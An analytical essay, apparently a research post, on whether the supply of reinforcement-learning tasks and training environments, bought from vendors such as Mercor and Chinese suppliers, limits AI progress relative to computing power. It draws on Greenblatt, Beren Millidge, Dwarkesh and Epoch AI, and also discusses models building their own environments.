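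Companies' dependence on this trade varies greatly. ChinaTalk cites reports that China provides half of AfterQuery's $100 million in annual revenue, but provided only 2% of Mercor's in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor wants more Asian business and plans to open an office in the region in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Micro1's founder says his company doesn't sell to Chinese model developers.

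Some of the products are standard datasets. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* explains that sellers can raise their profit margins by supplying the same dataset to many customers. ChinaTalk adds that sellers have a reason to sell quickly, because a task loses value as models improve. A Chinese laboratory can save computing power by buying products that American laboratories have already found useful.

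Chinese sellers are growing as well. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), they quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour. A record of a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). But customers have become more selective. They now run experiments to measure what purchased data adds to a model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

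### Whether supply has to keep up with computing power

Anthropic's spending on computing power for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from an estimated $1.2 billion or more in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion or more a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Mercor's revenue grew somewhat more slowly, though revenue is a rough guide to the number of sound tasks.

The supply of tasks and environments may not need to grow as fast as computing power. Under the formula from He and colleagues, the required supply grows much more slowly. If so, the second premise doesn't support the conclusion, because developers could fail to match the growth of computing power and still have enough tasks.

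But that result comes from small models, and it assumes that the new tasks are as good as the old ones. Laboratories also need tasks of the right difficulty, and the audit of SWE-Gym found the most flaws among the tasks that looked hardest. Kourabi and Patel report that one attempt to turn 450,000 proposed changes to public software into tasks left only 21,336, or fewer than 5%, after filtering. Laboratories could therefore have plenty of tasks overall but too few sound ones at the difficulty a frontier model needs.

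### What a small share of spending proves

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's figure is about 5% of OpenAI's, but this compares two different companies, and Anthropic's spending was only under discussion.

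Six months of the discussed spending would be half a billion dollars, or about 8% of what Anthropic spent, according to its accounts, on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

The supply of tasks can limit progress even when laboratories spend far less on tasks than on computing power. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and neither shows what an extra unit would add. Suppose a laboratory spends $19 billion on computing power and $1 billion on 500,000 sound tasks, which is every sound task that sellers can make that year. It would pay for more, but the extra tasks on offer are broken. Its spending on tasks stays at $1 billion because sound ones are scarce, even though another 50,000 would noticeably speed up its progress.

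A low share would be better evidence if the laboratory could buy more good tasks at the current price and chose not to, presumably because it expected more from spending the money elsewhere. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limits its revenue, which suggests that buyers want more than they can get. Buyers also turn tasks away, as the blacklisting of Chinese suppliers shows. Both could happen in a market with plenty of tasks but too few good ones.

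The price of tasks also affects which input runs out first. If tasks cost $200 each, $1 billion buys 5 million of them. On Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take $12 billion of computing power, about as much as Anthropic would use for training, research and internal purposes in a year at its early 2026 rate. A laboratory could therefore run short of processors. If tasks cost $2,000 each, the same money buys 500,000, and training on them would take only $1.2 billion of computing power, so the laboratory could have processors to spare.

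### Better environments as part of the trend

In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that further improvements to environments would help keep progress on its existing trend but wouldn't push it above that trend. He reasoned that much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 had already come from better environments. He was responding to some people's expectation of a sudden jump once laboratories replaced their poor early environments with good ones.

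He argues that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. The trend would flatten if these advances stopped, so forecasters should already expect the next one.

Greenblatt considers the objection that companies had neglected environments until recently. He replies that the people and money now going into environments would then come from other work that was nearly as useful, so the overall gain would be modest. He allows that environments could be a much better investment than everything else, but sees little public evidence for this.

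Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to rewards. OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad result had prompted rumours of a major advance in verifying answers. He guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software tasks, since a method for checking proofs in ordinary language might not help much with code. Google DeepMind had done about as well in the contest, probably without the same method.

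The following year fit Greenblatt's forecast reasonably well. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its earlier rate, while sales of training data grew several times over. His argument against a jump doesn't rule out a bottleneck, however. If the trend already depends on a steady supply of better environments, progress would slow when that supply failed. Greenblatt expected environment quality to be a substantial driver of progress, though probably not the most important one.

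### Paying people to make data

Greenblatt made a more directly relevant argument later, after an interview with Dwarkesh. He estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each AI company spent no more than about $100 million a year on having human experts label or make individual pieces of data. At that rate, a year's progress would take less than 16 months.

He gives five reasons:

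- Direct spending on data is small compared with spending on researchers and especially on computing power for experiments, and isn't growing very fast.
- Much of the improvement in data comes from research into better ways of producing it. Someone who designs a better filter for web pages needs to understand hardly any of the individual pages.
- AI speeds up the production of data more than it speeds up other work, so better models and better methods have probably improved environments more than extra human labour has.
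- Most human labelling requires generally good judgement, not more expertise than the model has.
- Skills seem to transfer. Anthropic doesn't appear to employ large numbers of mathematicians and cybersecurity experts as labellers, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

The argument about spending looks weaker given the 2026 sales figures. Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 alone had combined revenue of about $3.5 billion a year, by their latest reported figures. That is still much less than the roughly $31 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending on computing power for research and related uses, but it has grown quickly.

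The argument about Anthropic's experts is also open to doubt, because a company can hire experts indirectly. If Kourabi and Patel are right that Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment companies, its own staff list is a poor measure of how much expert work it buys.

Even if Greenblatt is right that limiting spending on human-made data to $100 million a year would slow progress by less than 25%, the data may be a good investment. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on it, that limit is a 90% cut. If the speed of progress is proportional to this spending raised to a fixed power, the power must be below about 0.125, so doubling the spending would speed up progress by at most about 9%.

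By comparison, the same extra $1 billion would raise Anthropic's yearly budget for research computing power by only about 8%, at its early 2026 rate. Progress would speed up by less than that unless it grows at least in proportion to computing power. Greenblatt's limit therefore leaves open whether the next $1 billion would help more if spent on data or on processors. The limit is also a personal estimate, not an experimental result.

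### Is most progress really progress in data?

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, makes the opposite case. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for a large part of this algorithmic progress.

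He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because it trained on more data, and that data was much closer to the tasks people test models on. Laboratories have also paid doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the abilities they want their models to have. He thinks even the arrival of RL was partly an advance in data, because base models first had to become good enough to earn some rewards.

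Beren admits that he offers little detailed evidence and proposes a test. Researchers could train an old and a new model design on both old and new data, using the same computing power each time, and see whether the new design or the new data helps more.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. The team took a publicly known method of building and training a model, and a public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. It trained small models using combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text was worth as much as 12.0 times more computing power, while newer model designs were worth 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent.

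This supports Beren for small models, but the ratio may not apply to frontier models. The experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many advances in model design make very large runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at this scale can't detect. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messy text too.

A rival account holds that some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas or data comes from using old ideas with more computing power. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most gains in pre-training efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example in which replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing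 power needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and 26 in one 30 times as large.

Epoch AI thinks both explanations play a part. It notes that the study extrapolates its results over a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing power. It also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

Beren and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things as data. The public text collections in the experiment improved mainly through wider collection and better filtering of web pages, which Beren would call progress in data and Greenblatt would call research. The result therefore suggests that data matters a great deal, but not that a laboratory has to pay experts to write it. The experiment also covers only pre-training, so it can't show how much new RL tasks contribute.

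### Learning too little from each task

Dwarkesh attributes the need for so many tasks to poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that models learn too little from each example. If a model learned ten times as much from each task, a laboratory could teach it the same amount with a tenth as many. Buying more tasks doesn't fix this inefficiency, and it may not be possible for work that no one can make replayable, such as building a company.

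Laboratories can reply that they can afford inefficient training because they pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. This answers the objection about cost, but not the one about the supply of problems. For example, if training required a million practice elections and nobody could stage them, spreading the cost over many users wouldn't help.

Dwarkesh thinks laboratories should learn from the work their models do for customers. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models, which currently does little to improve them. Anthropic's filing suggests the lower end of that range, since serving paying and free users took at most about a third of its computing power in the first half of 2026. Customer work would expose a model to mistakes and situations that environment builders had not anticipated, but the model would still need a way to learn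 from events that happen only once.

Beren also takes the reliance on handmade environments as a sign that models lack something important. He compares it to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose developers tried to write down specialists' knowledge rule by rule. He argues that building environments for every human skill would be slow and extremely expensive, and this moved him slightly towards expecting human-level AI later.

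Training models on environments built for particular tasks can have large effects even if developers don't cover every skill. They can keep finding valuable tasks that models do badly, build environments for them and include those in the next training run. Each round also helps with some tasks that nobody trained for. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh, Beren said it was unlikely that models would excel only at what people put into environments, because RL already generalises to some extent.

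### Models that build their own training environments

The supply of tasks would stop depending on human labour if models could make good ones themselves. A better model would build better environments, which would train a still better model. Dwarkesh says copying software could help because the copy becomes an environment for computer use and building it is good practice in coding.

Part of this loop already exists. Agents build ordinary coding environments for about $20 each, and ChinaTalk says it may eventually be easier for a lab to have GPT-6 Astra make an environment than to buy one. Companies that depend on selling simple environments may therefore lose business to their customers' models.

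The loop speeds up only if each round adds more than the one before. Suppose the first round raises a model's score by 10 points. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each adds 20% more, the first five rounds add about 74 points, and the gains keep growing. So far, models that set and graded their own problems have looked more like the first case, since their scores soon levelled off.

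Greenblatt expected the effect to build up gradually, because models can help people make environments long before they can do it alone. In 2025, he guessed that making a high-quality new class of environments without much help would require at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is for 50% reliability, so it doesn't show that models have reached this level.

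Automated research might also strengthen the loop by improving training data. Dwarkesh Podcast relays Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pre-training data are the kind an AI researcher could find through trial and error, training small models on different text and comparing the results. Progress in data could then speed up even if people produced no more of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the company's filing as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, its core business plan. The plan shows how much Anthropic is counting on such a loop, but it isn't evidence that the loop will work.

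John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, says in the discussion with Beren that a model doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive just because it writes far more code than a person. He says its weaknesses, including poor judgement and a limited ability to check its own work, still slow the work down. Both weaknesses matter for building environments, because a model that can't tell when a grader is wrong will pass the error on to the model it trains.

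Safety concerns can also interrupt the supply. Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.
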